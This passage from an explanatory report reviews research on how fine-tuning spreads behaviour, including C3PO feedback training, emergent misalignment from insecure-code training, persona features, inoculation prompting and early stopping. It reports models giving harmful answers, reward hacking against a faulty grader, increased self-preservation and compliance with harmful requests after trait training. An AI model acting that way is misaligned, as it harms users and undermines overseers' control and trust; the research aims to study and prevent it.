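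where DPO is direct preference optimisation, SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and the two λs set how strongly the model must keep its old behaviour. Like the regulariser, it has one part for the change and another for everything that should stay the same.

The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table, the first score shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, and the second shows how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply. An ideal method would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

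| Method | Change where relevant | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Preference training on relevant requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO produced slightly less of the wanted change but avoided most of the unwanted change. The first row matters as much for users, because that prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant and the model still applied it too widely. A standing instruction to be blunt could affect the nurse's other letters in the same way. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, and current models are probably better at judging relevance than a small model from 2023. But the file-based memory system tested in 2026 also applied preferences too widely.

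Stephan and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each piece of feedback. When they added two adapters together, the model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as it had followed each alone, and its behaviour where neither applied changed no more than it had with a single adapter. They tested only ten pairs, so it is unclear how many adapters a user could combine before the adapters interfere with each other.

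### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The goblin behaviour spread to new settings but did not otherwise change. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one behaviour could also produce a different and much worse one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

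Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team picked its eight main questions because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was about 20% on those questions, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67). A test on small models can therefore miss spillover that a larger deployed model would show.

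Other training data produces the effect more easily, including in smaller models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) caused it in GPT-4.1 by training the model only on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This is a bad sign for training objectives tailored to individual users, because people with unusual tastes need them most.

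Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation, similar to the first view of control, is that fine-tuning selects a character the model learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o's internal states that could push the model towards misalignment. In the pretraining text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the same technique returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

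*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the cause more directly. Blocking a small set of the model's pre-existing internal directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to a model without that fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the directions contribute to broad misalignment, at least in the models tested.

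A related explanation stresses what the training examples imply about the writer's intentions, because training on insecure code that was written on request causes little broad misalignment. But intent can't fully explain the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were trained on real answers from a chemistry forum, the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Further training may partly erase the good behaviour that earlier fine-tuning added.

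Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found signs of such erasure in one of their models. They used prompts, examples, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to raise 24 traits, one at a time, in three models, and measured the effect on the other 23. Whichever trait they trained, Qwen3.5-9B tended to shift towards its base model, showing less concern for the user and refusing fewer harmful requests.

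On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the trained one. Some of these changes were unwelcome. Training the models to be cooperative raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. The changes were also hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5, given descriptions of the traits, forecast the direction correctly 64% of the time at best. The best predictor was how the same training had changed other models. A developer could therefore learn something from a trial on a cheaper model, but would still have to test the model it intended to use. Hunter and colleagues note that their training examples never show one trait in isolation, so part of the spillover may come from the data.

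Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment may be weaker than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, mainly because those examples had a different length. When the lengths were equalised, models could become misaligned again. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can't yet choose between explanations of emergent misalignment, because each is based on different models, data and training. They also show that two models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so a change that lowers the rate may leave some of the behaviours in place.

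### What each remedy needs to know in advance

Developers can choose among several remedies, which differ mainly in how much they have to know about the problem before it appears.

| Remedy | What the developer has to know | Weakness in the tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a reward and filtering data | The unwanted behaviour and its cause | OpenAI found the cause too late for GPT-5.5 |
| An instruction during use | The unwanted behaviour | The tendency remains in the weights |
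| C3PO | Where the behaviour belongs, and similar requests where it does not | The model follows the feedback slightly less |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | Some prompts still bring the trait out |
| Early stopping | A test that detects the unwanted behaviour | It can miss what the test does not cover |
| Blocking internal directions | Which directions carry the behaviour | It needs access to the model's internal states |
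| Persona-preserving regularisation | A default persona worth keeping | Tests cover only small models |

The pattern in the second row can be a serious weakness. *Persona Hierarchy Model* trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request. With a system prompt instructing it to refuse such requests, the model still accepted 26.2% of them.

Inoculation prompting aims to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait by asking for that trait during training. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, but they wanted it to learn only the capitals. They put "You always speak in Spanish." before each example and left the line out after training. The model then answered in English, often in capitals. They suggest that the line already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit. In a second paper, also called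 *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the method kept nearly all of a trained playfulness while removing almost all of the brevity that came with it.

The nurse's developer could use this method if its examples of firm letters were also long. It would put "You write long letters." before each example during training and remove the line later. Tan and colleagues used the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment and greatly reduced it for three datasets. But the trait can return. A model trained this way on insecure code still gave misaligned answers when a later prompt said it wrote insecure code. In the programming test with the faulty grader, the rate of reward hacking was still 23% to 45% with inoculation, and the gain in accuracy was lost.

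Early stopping needs no description of the trait, only a way to detect it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the coding task. Qwen3-235B was one of the two open models that had become misaligned in both training runs. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, its early copy did about as badly as the fully trained one. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell, and none of the training schedules they tried gave a clearly better balance between the two. This is compatible with the 93% average if the last part of training lowers the loss without adding much skill.

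Persona-preserving regularisation requires the least foresight about what might go wrong. A developer could have used it on the Nerdy mode without anticipating the goblins, and it might well have limited their spread. Its weakness is that it assumes the default persona is already right for everyone outside the mode, so it would preserve the default's faults too. It also protects only behaviour that shows up on the requests used in training.

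It also doesn't separate the different settings in which one person uses the assistant. If the nurse asks for bluntness and the developer trains the model to be blunt under her own system prompt, it may also be blunt in her letters to the patient's family. C3PO is the only remedy in the table designed for this problem, and it relies on GPT-4 to guess from one sentence where the feedback should apply. GPT-4 could guess well from "Be blunt with my landlord", but if she only said "Be blunt", the assistant would have to ask her where she wanted it.
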